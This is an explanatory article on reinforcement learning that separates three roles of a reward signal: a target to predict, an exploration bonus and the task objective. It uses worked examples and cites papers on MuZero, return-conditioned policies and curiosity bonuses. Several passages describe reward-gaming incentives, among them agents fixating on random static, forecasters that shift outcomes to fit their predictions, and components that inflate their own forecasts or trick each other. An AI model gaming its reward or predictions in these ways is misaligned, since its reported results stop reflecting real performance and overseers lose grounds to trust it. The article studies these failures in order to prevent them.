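# Separating the Roles of a Reward Function: Prediction Target, Exploration Bonus and Task Objective

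## Rewards and the three jobs they are given

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Unlike in supervised learning, where each training example comes with its answer, nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Researchers have applied these methods to board games, video games and robots, and developers now also use them to train large language models.

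In the simplest case, the reward's only job is to express what the designer wants. In working agents, it tends to have two more. Parts of the agent learn to predict the reward, and designers add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, because an agent that only repeats previously rewarded actions may never find ones that lead to higher reward.

### Once round the loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. The environment is a column of five squares, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom square. The agent starts in one of the three squares between them and can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 for every other move.

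The square the agent occupies is the state, its move is the action, and the amount it receives is the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its moves, such as "always move down" or "toss a coin". Here the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process, and most of the theory assumes one.

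What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onward, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Number the three middle squares from the top, and suppose the agent always moves down:

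| Discount factor | Value of square 1 | Value of square 2 | Value of square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts, so squares 1 and 2 have a value of 0. At $\gamma = 1$, moving up from square 2 and coming back later has the same value as moving straight down, so the values don't favor the shorter route. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value (the value of taking a given action in a given square) is 0.9 for moving down from square 2 and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for moving up, so the shortest route has the higher value. Murphy treats the discount as the designer's choice, just like the reward itself, so a small part of the goal is already set outside the reward.

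A learning agent does not start with this table. It can build one from experience with the temporal-difference update, which after each step moves the estimate for the old state $s$ part of the way towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted estimate for the new state $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose the agent walks down from square 1 three times, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. After the first walk, the estimate for square 3 is 0.5 and the others are still 0. After the second, the estimates for squares 3 and 2 are 0.75 and 0.225. After the third, the estimates for squares 3, 2 and 1 are 0.875, 0.45 and about 0.10. Each of these walks extends the effect of the single reward at the bottom up by one square, and with more walks the estimates approach the middle row of the table.

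### Where reward enters the agent

Larger agents store their policies and estimates in neural networks, and reward can affect four components. Training shifts the *policy* towards actions that preceded high returns. The *value estimator*, or critic, learns to forecast the return. Many algorithms, called actor-critic methods, train the two together because comparing outcomes with the critic's forecasts gives the policy a much less noisy training signal than the raw return.

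Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the results of an action. It usually predicts the next reward as well as the next state, so the agent can test plans in the model before acting. A *reward model*, by contrast, is a network that produces the reward the agent receives. Developers train it on human or automated judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is.

Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data gathered by another. Several of the designs that separate the jobs of reward depend on it.

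### Written rewards, learned rewards and values

In the column of squares, the reward is a hand-written rule that any program can evaluate. For many tasks, such a rule is hard to write. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame of the game often does not show whether the agent has done this, so the agent's developers trained a network on a large collection of paired video and text to score how well the last few frames match the instruction.

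Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, set out a common recipe for learning a reward from human choices. A person sees two short clips of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$, and picks one. The recipe assumes that the person picks $h$ with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s'_t)\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The recipe then adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can. If the learned rewards in one clip add up to 3 and in the other to 2, the model expects people to prefer the former 73% of the time. A learned reward is therefore already a forecast, of what people would choose, before any agent trains on it.

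A weakness of the recipe is that it can treat value as reward. Entering square 3 gives no reward, but square 3 has a value of 1 because the goal is one step away. A person comparing clips will reasonably prefer the one that ends in square 3 to the one that ends in square 1, and the recipe then assigns reward to being in square 3. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant.

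That can change which policy is best, even though it seems to help by rewarding the agent for getting closer. If the agent starts in square 3 and gets 0.25 each time it enters that square, with the discount still at 0.9, moving to square 2 and back forever returns about 1.18. Finishing returns only 1, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

### The three jobs

A *prediction target* is a quantity that some part of the agent learns to forecast. For a critic it is the return, and for a world model it may be the next reward. The system must record the signal accurately, and the signal's average must stay stable while the agent is learning it. Individual rewards can still vary. A square that gives a reward of 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin is a good target, and the correct forecast is 1. But if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and a faulty sensor misses half of all arrivals,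 the critic learns to forecast 0.5.

An *exploration bonus* is the part of the reward given for novelty, surprise or information. DeepSea, one of the test environments in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022), shows why an agent needs one. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid, drops one row per step, and chooses each time whether to go left or right. The goal is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right at every step to reach it. On a grid of 30 rows, an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal roughly once in a billion episodes. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so until the agent reaches the goal, its only feedback discourages the moves that lead there.

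The exploration bonus must shrink as the agent learns. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, so a bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the original problem. A simple example of a shrinking bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state. It equals 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

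A bonus that fades can still be a poor one, because the designer wants exploration to produce information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine on which the agent must choose once, at startup, between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits and colours running. Under the count-based bonus they analyse, every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 steps or more chooses the display.

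The *task objective* is what the designer wants achieved and judges the agent by. The *task reward* is the part of the reward by which the designer tries to express it. This signal must stay fixed, and it only has to rank outcomes correctly. Marklund and colleagues say that a designer prefers one policy to another when its average reward is higher. Doubling every reward preserves that order but makes every forecast of a trained critic wrong by a factor of two, so the reward can be changed in different ways depending on which job it does. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the order in a task that never ends, but it may not in a task that can end. If the agent in the column gets an extra 0.2 for each step, again at a discount of 0.9, wandering between squares 1 and 2 forever returns 2, while walking straight down from square 1 returns about 1.35.

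### The mixed reward

The usual way to combine a task with exploration is to add the two payments together:

$$r_t = r_t^{E} + \lambda\, r_t^{I}$$

Here $r^E$ is the task reward and $r^I$ the exploration bonus. The superscripts stand for "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", the usual terms for the two in the research literature. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) write the mixed reward in this form in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the same sum with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. Some papers use "intrinsic" more loosely. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, counts the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic and the reward for proper formatting as intrinsic, though formatting has nothing to do with novelty.

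The bonus weight $\lambda$ sets how much new experience counts relative to success at the task. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent trains on the task reward alone. With the count-based bonus, the first visit to a square earns a tenth as much as reaching the goal when $\lambda = 0.1$, and ten times as much when $\lambda = 10$. Caron and colleagues interpret the sum of task reward and weighted bonus as a softened version of a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises the task return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. They also reduce the weight during training.

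The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Schäfer and colleagues found that a large bonus can distort training while a small one has too little effect to produce exploration, and what counts as large depends on the task. According to Chen and colleagues, practitioners commonly search extensively over values of $\lambda$, then keep the chosen value fixed for the whole run. Even then, the policy with the highest mixed return may not have the highest task return. The mixed reward is also a poor prediction target, because the critic must predict a quantity that changes as the agent learns. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, entering the bottom square gives a reward of 2 the first time and 1.1 the hundredth time.

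### One number or several

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can express even the task objective alone. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these requirements exclude goals under which some outcomes cannot be compared, or under which some goods have no common measure. Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal", which in this field sometimes means maximising return and sometimes means an accomplishment such as grasping a spoon, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes.

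*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) comes closest in this dispute to discussing the three jobs. It replies to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. The mixed reward is such a combination, but an unusual one, because its exploration bonus should vanish over time while its task reward stays fixed.

Keeping the terms apart requires a second policy, which takes extra training, as Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge, and has to learn from data that another policy gathered. This may be unnecessary when the task is easy and the bonus causes few problems. Designers have to decide when prediction, exploration and the task objective can share one number and when they need separate training.

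## Reward as something to predict

Some part of an agent usually has to predict reward before the agent can act on it. That part only needs to predict accurately, while the policy should make reward high. Mixing up these aims in training can make the predictions less accurate, the agent's choices worse, or both.

### The critic and the reward head

At each step, a critic moves its estimate $V(s)$ part of the way toward the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The target minus the estimate is the temporal-difference error. After the three walks down the column, the estimates for squares 3 and 2 were 0.875 and 0.45. On a fourth walk, the agent moves from square 2 to square 3 and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45 = 0.3375, so with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for square 2 rises to about 0.62, closer to its true value of 0.9.

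The critic can learn from a step without reward because its target contains its own forecast for square 3. But training could then reduce the error either by raising the forecast for square 2 or by lowering the forecast for square 3. Gradient descent on half the squared error would do both, and here it would cut the forecast for square 3 to about 0.72, although the square's true value is 1. Most implementations therefore treat the target as a fixed number during the update.

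MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules, also predicts individual rewards. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward; the reward output is called the reward head. The third takes each hidden state and outputs a value and move probabilities.

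To train the networks, MuZero replays a stretch of recorded play through the model and adds up three kinds of error over $K = 5$ imagined steps (the full formula also penalises large weights):

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)$$

The reward prediction $r$ is trained to match the observed reward $u$. The value prediction $v$ is trained to match $z$, which combines the next few observed rewards with a later value estimate. The move probabilities $p$ are trained to match $\pi$, the result of a look-ahead search. Only $\pi$ favours moves that lead to high reward.

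The model needs to predict reward as well as value. When the agent in the column moves from square 3 to the bottom, the value drops from 1 to 0 because the episode ends. Without a reward prediction, an agent that imagines this move can't tell whether it is about to collect a reward or its value estimates are inconsistent. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes makes this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*.

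### When reward is the only target

A network can predict reward almost perfectly and still learn very little from doing so. On the 30-row DeepSea grid, an agent that moves at random almost never finds the goal. Until it does, the reward head only needs to detect whether the agent moved right, which incurs a small penalty. The critic also needs the row, which determines how many penalties may lie ahead, but neither needs the column. When the agent first reaches the goal, the network may therefore have no features that distinguish the goal corner from the rest of the bottom row.

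Auxiliary tasks are extra predictions that developers add to improve these features. For example, predicting the next square requires both row and column at every step, even when there is no reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) added several such tasks to an actor-critic agent. In one, the network looked at a few recent frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples ended in a reward, so the network could no longer score well by always answering "zero". With all the added tasks, the agent learned about ten times faster on average on a set of three-dimensional mazes.

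Predicting everything has a drawback too, because a network that must reconstruct the whole screen spends capacity on irrelevant detail. A display of random digits could use up much of that capacity. MuZero does not require its hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and it still outscored the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout, and compared the returns that the models predicted with the true ones. The errors grew as the policy being evaluated became less like the one that had collected the training data, which limited how much the agent could improve by planning. MuZero's search partly compensates by favouring moves that the current policy already makes likely, for which the model is more accurate. Any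 model tested away from its training data would show some of this error, so the result doesn't show that predicting only reward, value and policy caused it.

### Why accuracy needs its own signal

Training every part of an agent to raise reward could make it worse at perceiving danger. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a human brain that learns this way. When something very bad happens, the learning rule adjusts connections throughout the brain to make such events less likely in similar situations. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, and opens his eyes to see a huge spider running at him. The rule makes camping less appealing, as intended, but it also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

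*The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, divides learning between two subsystems. An epistemic subsystem learns what is true, and an instrumental subsystem learns what to do using feedback from the first. A critic and a policy are a simple example. Demski argues that a forecaster gets its direction of improvement "for free". If it predicted 0.45 and observed 0.9, it should have predicted a higher number. But an agent that moves down and gets a reward of 0.9 doesn't learn what moving up would have brought, so it can't tell from the reward alone whether it chose well.

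Whether Ned learns to stop seeing spiders depends on what triggers the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a fright and 10 for a bite, and a spider that Ned fails to notice bites him half the time. Seeing the spider and running away gives a penalty of 1, while missing it gives an average penalty of 5, so a learning rule that counts bites preserves his ability to see spiders. If the rule counts only fright, which his own recognition triggers, missing the spider brings no penalty, and he learns to miss it. Training an agent's vision on a video game's score usually resembles the case where bites count, because the game computes the score and an agent that misreads the screen loses points.

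The danger is greater when training can change the component that produces the number being maximized. A critic trained to raise its own forecasts could predict 100 for every square in the column, and a world model trained to raise imagined returns could learn to predict reward everywhere. This matters for agents such as Dreamer, which, as He and colleagues note, compute their policies entirely from model-generated data.

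Demski's contrast between predicting and acting also needs qualifying. The critic's target for square 2, about 0.79, was just its own discounted forecast for square 3, and it was too low. Demski also acknowledges that policy gradient methods can learn to act without a forecaster, by making actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. However, their updates are much noisier, and he thinks these methods also depend on the agent returning to similar situations many times. A separate forecaster therefore makes learning much more efficient, but it may not be necessary.

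A complete barrier between reward and the epistemic part is harder to defend. A forecaster has limited capacity and should use it on things that matter, which Demski counts as a serious objection to his own two-part scheme. He also fears that letting practical concerns influence the forecasts could corrupt them. According to Byrnes, the brain seems to allow limited influence, since some higher-level sensory systems appear to receive a separate reward for attending to important things, good or bad. With a signal like that, Ned would gain nothing by failing to notice the spider.

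Giving errors more weight in some situations than in others doesn't change the best forecast for any situation, provided the network has enough capacity, but giving them more weight for some outcomes does. Suppose one scuttling sound in ten comes from a spider. If errors count nine times as much when there is a spider, the forecast with the lowest weighted squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The half-and-half sampling that Jaderberg and colleagues used distorts reward forecasts in the same way, but their agent uses that prediction task only to shape its features and never acts on the forecasts.

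Demski also worries that an agent pursuing utility with one part and accuracy with another might try to remove the division. Byrnes thinks such an agent can be stable. He would not retrain his own low-level vision to maximise reward even if he could, because he wants to see the world accurately. But he accepts that the agent's parts could start trying to trick each other.

### Asking for a high return

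Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer treat choosing an action as a prediction problem. Both train a network on recorded episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. To use the network, an operator enters a high return, and the network outputs the actions that tended to go with such returns. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the return still requested.

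*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer as close to conditional imitation, with no value function and no temporal-difference updates. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, may not be essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small ordinary network trained the same way matches the Decision Transformer on most tasks in a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

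Conditioning a network on a desired return fails when returns depend on luck. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 10 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.01 or else nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. Suppose the data contain 1,000 episodes of each action, and the gamble wins ten times. All ten episodes with a return of 100 are gambles, so a network conditioned on a return of 100 always gambles and averages 1. More data won't help, because the losing gambles never return 100.

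Asking for a return of 10 works here, but asking for a modest return can also fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while one of two gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. In randomly collected data, that gamble produces a third of the episodes with a return of 1. A network trained on this data and asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

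Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these methods reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no information about luck. That is, given the starting state and the actions, this knowledge must not change the probabilities of the states along the way. A return of 100 fails this test because it occurs only when the gamble wins.

Their repair, ESPER, groups episodes so that the group label helps predict the agent's actions but not the environment's chance events. It then replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group. In the two-action example, the gambles would form one group with an average of about 1, and the sure payments would form another with an average of 10. A request for a return of 10 would then select the sure payment.

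Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values from recorded data. The best possible average in each task is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, with an opponent that sometimes ignores a column | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048, a sliding number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

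The Connect Four comparison is uncertain because the paper's text gives the Decision Transformer no more than 0.2 on that task. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million frames than with 5% of them.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not handle chance in the rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. Their method replaces the requested return with a learned summary of the future, and penalises the summary for containing information about chance rewards or transitions. In one test, the better of two actions gives a reward 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the worse one gives a reward 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Ordinary return conditioning chooses each action half the time, but Yang and colleagues' method almost always chooses the better one.

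This method learns a value function to choose which summary to request, and ESPER learns to predict average returns. Both fixes therefore reintroduce a prediction of expected return, which the original methods did not use.

Opponents create a similar problem, since a high return may only mean that the opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that an earlier fix, conditioning on the worst-case return, is accurate only in deterministic environments.

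This matters more in practice when the environment is more random. Many standard tests involve little randomness, which helps explain the methods' early success. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that behaviour is near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change in the environment can change performance abruptly. Jürgen Schmidhuber acknowledged the difficulty in his original 2019 proposal and suggested using expected returns when chance is involved.

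*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that imitating successful episodes is safe when the definition of success matches the objective. If each episode in the two-action example is labeled a success with a probability equal to its return divided by 100, sure payments succeed 10% of the time and gambles 1%. When the data contain equal numbers of both, a policy that imitates the successes chooses the sure payment ten times out of eleven, and the average return rises from 5.5 to about 9.2. If only returns above 10 count as success, every success is a gamble, and imitating the successes lowers the average to 1.

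Russo proves that exact imitation under the matching definition never lowers performance, but the improvement may be tiny. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Stricter thresholds can speed up learning, but thresholds that are too strict select volatile actions over good ones.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Ned's training pulled his perception away from the truth. In the reverse case, a forecaster can lower its error by changing the world to fit its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

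Suppose a model forecasts the probability $f$ that a shop will sell out, and customers respond to the published forecast so that the true probability becomes $q = 0.2 + 0.6f$. If developers repeatedly retrain the model on the latest outcomes, a forecast of 0.7 moves to 0.62, then to about 0.57, and eventually settles at 0.5, where it equals the true probability. The average squared error there is 0.25. A published forecast of 1 is overconfident, because the shop then sells out only 80% of the time, but it changes customers' behaviour enough to lower the error to 0.2.

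The slope of the average error $L$ shows which kinds of training lead there:

$$\frac{dL}{df} = 2(f - q) + 0.6\,(1 - 2f)$$

The first term moves the forecast towards the outcome, and the second moves the outcome towards the forecast. At $f = 0.6$ they are 0.08 and −0.12. The second is larger in magnitude, so raising the forecast further lowers the error. Ordinary supervised training uses only the first term because it treats recorded outcomes as fixed. Reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward uses both.

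An outer loop can also create an incentive to influence the outcomes being predicted, for instance if developers run several forecasters and keep the ones with the lowest errors. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested for this incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their test, an action lowers the current reward but raises the next one, so a learner meant to maximize only immediate reward should avoid it. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, sometimes failed this test, and so did systems with an outer loop that adjusts the learners.

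The same risk exists inside an agent. The critic's forecasts train the policy, and the policy determines which returns follow. If the policy also earned reward for the critic's accuracy, it could move between squares 1 and 2 forever, where a forecast of 0 is always correct. (Some exploration bonuses do the opposite and pay the agent for prediction errors.)

The simplest precaution is to train forecasters only on the gap between forecast and outcome, and to keep accuracy out of the policy's reward. This does not cover outer loops, for which Krueger and colleagues propose moving the learners between several copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes one copy does not stay to benefit. With this change, the systems that had failed their tests passed them. The method needs separate copies, but a forecaster whose announcements reach a single market has only one. Developers can instead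 score that forecaster on forecasts they kept secret, but those scores only measure how well it predicts a market that has not seen its forecasts.

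## The exploration bonus

Training a critic or a world model reduces its prediction errors, but many exploration bonuses reward the policy for finding situations where those errors are large. Others reward it for reaching rare states or for gathering evidence about how the environment works. These bonuses differ in how they treat noise and in whether they fall to zero once there is nothing left to learn.

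### Four kinds of bonus

*Visit-count bonuses* reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. Under the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus, the reward shrinks with each visit to a state, but the total keeps growing. One hundred visits to a single state give a total of about 18.6, while one hundred visits spread evenly over four states give about 34.6. The bonus therefore favours variety whether or not the agent learns anything from it.

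Exact counts are no help when no two observations are identical, as with camera images. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2016, the pseudo-count, which works from a predictor. If the predictor gives an observation probability $\rho$ before seeing it and $\rho'$ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the predicted probability of an observation rises from 0.25 to 0.4 after one more sighting, the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises only to 0.2574, the pseudo-count is about 25, because another sighting of a familiar observation barely changes the prediction.

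*Prediction error* pays for surprise. A model $f$ predicts the next state $s'$ from the state $s$ and the action $a$, and the bonus is the size of its mistake:

$$r^I = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2$$

An exploration bonus equal to the model's squared prediction error fades where the model can learn to predict the outcome. But if a display shows 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, the best forecast is 0.5, and the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the model trains.

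*Random network distillation* also uses a prediction error, but its target is deterministic. Developers give one network random weights and never train it. They train a second network to reproduce the first one's output on the observations that the agent collects, and the bonus is the remaining error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as encouraging visits to rarely seen states. The bonus for the coin display fades because the second network soon learns to match the output for both pictures. The bonus can stay high on a screen of static, where every picture is new.

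*Information gain* pays for learning about the environment itself. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment responds, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expected gain from an action is the uncertainty about the next state, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew $\theta$:

$$H\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\big]$$

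Suppose a display always shows 0 or always shows 1, and the agent thinks both equally likely. Looking at it earns a bonus of 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Tossing a coin the agent knows is fair earns 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, the first toss earns about 0.28 bits. After fifty heads and fifty tails, another toss earns 0.007 bits.

Caron and colleagues prove that information gain tends to zero if the agent's beliefs settle on the truth, and that the value estimates then approach those for the task reward alone. They note that prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy environment. But the proof assumes exact Bayesian beliefs, which take too much computation to maintain over the weights of a large network. A common approximation trains several networks and uses their disagreement as the bonus. If half the networks predict 0 with certainty and half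 predict 1 with certainty, the bonus is one bit, and if all of them predict an even chance, it is zero. The bonus is also zero when the networks all make the same wrong forecast, even though there is still something to learn.

Designers can make any bonus fade by shrinking its weight. Yuan and colleagues multiply the weight by $1-\kappa$ at each step, so with $\kappa = 0.01$ it falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. The weight shrinks at the same rate whether or not the agent has found anything.

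### Opposite signs for the model and the policy

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, begins with a design that he had proposed a year earlier. The policy earns reward whenever the world model's prediction is wrong, so the two push the same error in opposite directions:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \lVert M_w(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights of the world model $M$, and $\pi$ is the policy.

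For example, an environment might contain a switch that always turns on a lamp. The model initially gives the lamp a 0.5 probability of lighting, and each press moves this forecast halfway to 1. The policy receives a reward of 0.25 for the first press, 0.0625 for the second and about 0.016 for the third. By then other parts of the environment offer larger rewards, which Schmidhuber calls boredom. The policy is trained to increase prediction error and the model to reduce it. These opposite objectives work well together because the policy gathers data where the model is weakest, and the model's learning then removes the reason to stay. The two updates must be kept separate, because a world model trained to increase its own prediction error would learn to make wrong predictions.

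*Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) argues that generative adversarial networks are a special case of this game. One network produces images, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Noise causes no trouble there because whether an image belongs to the real set is fixed.

Most environments have some random outcomes, so the policy can find prediction errors that no amount of learning will remove. The usual illustration is an agent that stops in front of a television showing static. If the screen gives a bonus of 0.25 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, staying there forever gives a discounted total of 2.5, before the bonus is weighted. Reaching the goal in the column of squares returns at most 1, so the agent does better by watching the screen if the bonus weight is above 0.4.

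Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the policy for improvement in the model's predictions. An extra network estimates how reliable the model's prediction is in each situation, and the reward is the change in that estimate after the model learns from the latest observation. Static produces large errors that never shrink, so the policy gets no reward for watching it. Schmidhuber tested the method in an environment with 100 states, whose responses were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search. He did not compare the method with the older bonus for prediction error, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead.

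Rewarding improvement also steers the agent towards whatever is easy to learn. Schmidhuber wanted this, since an agent can then start with the easy parts and move on to harder ones. But the agent may abandon something learnable because early progress is too slow to bring much reward.

In his later design from 1997, two policies inside one agent bet on the outcome of an experiment, and the loser gives reward to the winner. The policies lose the incentive to explore outcomes that both can predict or that neither can predict yet.

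Reversing the sign of the policy's reward produces a different failure. If the agent loses reward for every prediction error, the highest possible return is 0, which it can get by staying somewhere dark where nothing changes. Learning about the lamp would give it rewards of -0.25, then -0.0625, and so on, with no later gain. The table compares the three rules.

| Situation | Reward for error | Penalty for error | Reward for improvement |
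|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, first press | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| Lamp, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen of random 0s and 1s | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dark room example comes from a debate about theories that brains act to minimise surprise. Defenders of these theories reply that animals expect light and food, so a dark room would surprise them. On this account, the animal's forecasts contain its goals. An agent built this way can't correct those forecasts to match a dark, empty room without giving up its goals.

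### One loss for two jobs

Training a world model to minimize prediction error and a policy to maximize the same error can also work in a large agent. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) built such an agent, *BYOL-Explore*, for video games and simulated three-dimensional rooms.

An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A network with memory summarises the past, takes in the agent's next few actions, and predicts the lists for the images that follow. For a prediction $g$ and a target $f$, the loss is

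$$\left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed. The target comes from a slow copy of the encoder, which moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder after each update. The bonus for reaching an image is the sum of the losses on all earlier predictions of that image. The program divides the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, and in most experiments it uses only the part above the running average.

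The two uses don't conflict because gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the world model, while reward training raises the bonus by changing the agent's choice of actions. Reward training receives the bonus as a plain number, so it can't directly increase the bonus by making the model worse.

The encoder could still reduce the loss to zero by turning every image into the same list, which would also make the bonus zero. The fixed target and the slow copy discourage this. Guo and colleagues' intuition is that the encoder starts by predicting random features of the future, which forces it to pick up useful information, and the slow copy then absorbs that information and becomes a better target. In an experiment, a version whose target copy never changed did much worse, which supports part of this explanation.

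On the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, the agent almost reached human level on average, and a version trained on longer sequences beat the human score in all ten. The eight three-dimensional tasks require long chains of actions. In one, the agent must find a bat, use it to knock down a ball, and put the ball on a sensor to open a chamber with an apple inside. The agent did well on five of these tasks and beat the human score on four. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress, and random network distillation got no reward on most of the tasks.

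Guo and colleagues also built a noisy version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which static beside the game picture changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The agent whose bonus came from random network distillation kept doing nothing and stopped scoring. BYOL-Explore continued to play well, though with a larger predictor than in the ordinary games. Its encoder can lower the loss by leaving out features that don't help predict the future, such as the static. The target in random network distillation is fixed, so the noise stays in it. In principle, an encoder could also leave out something that matters but is hard to predict.

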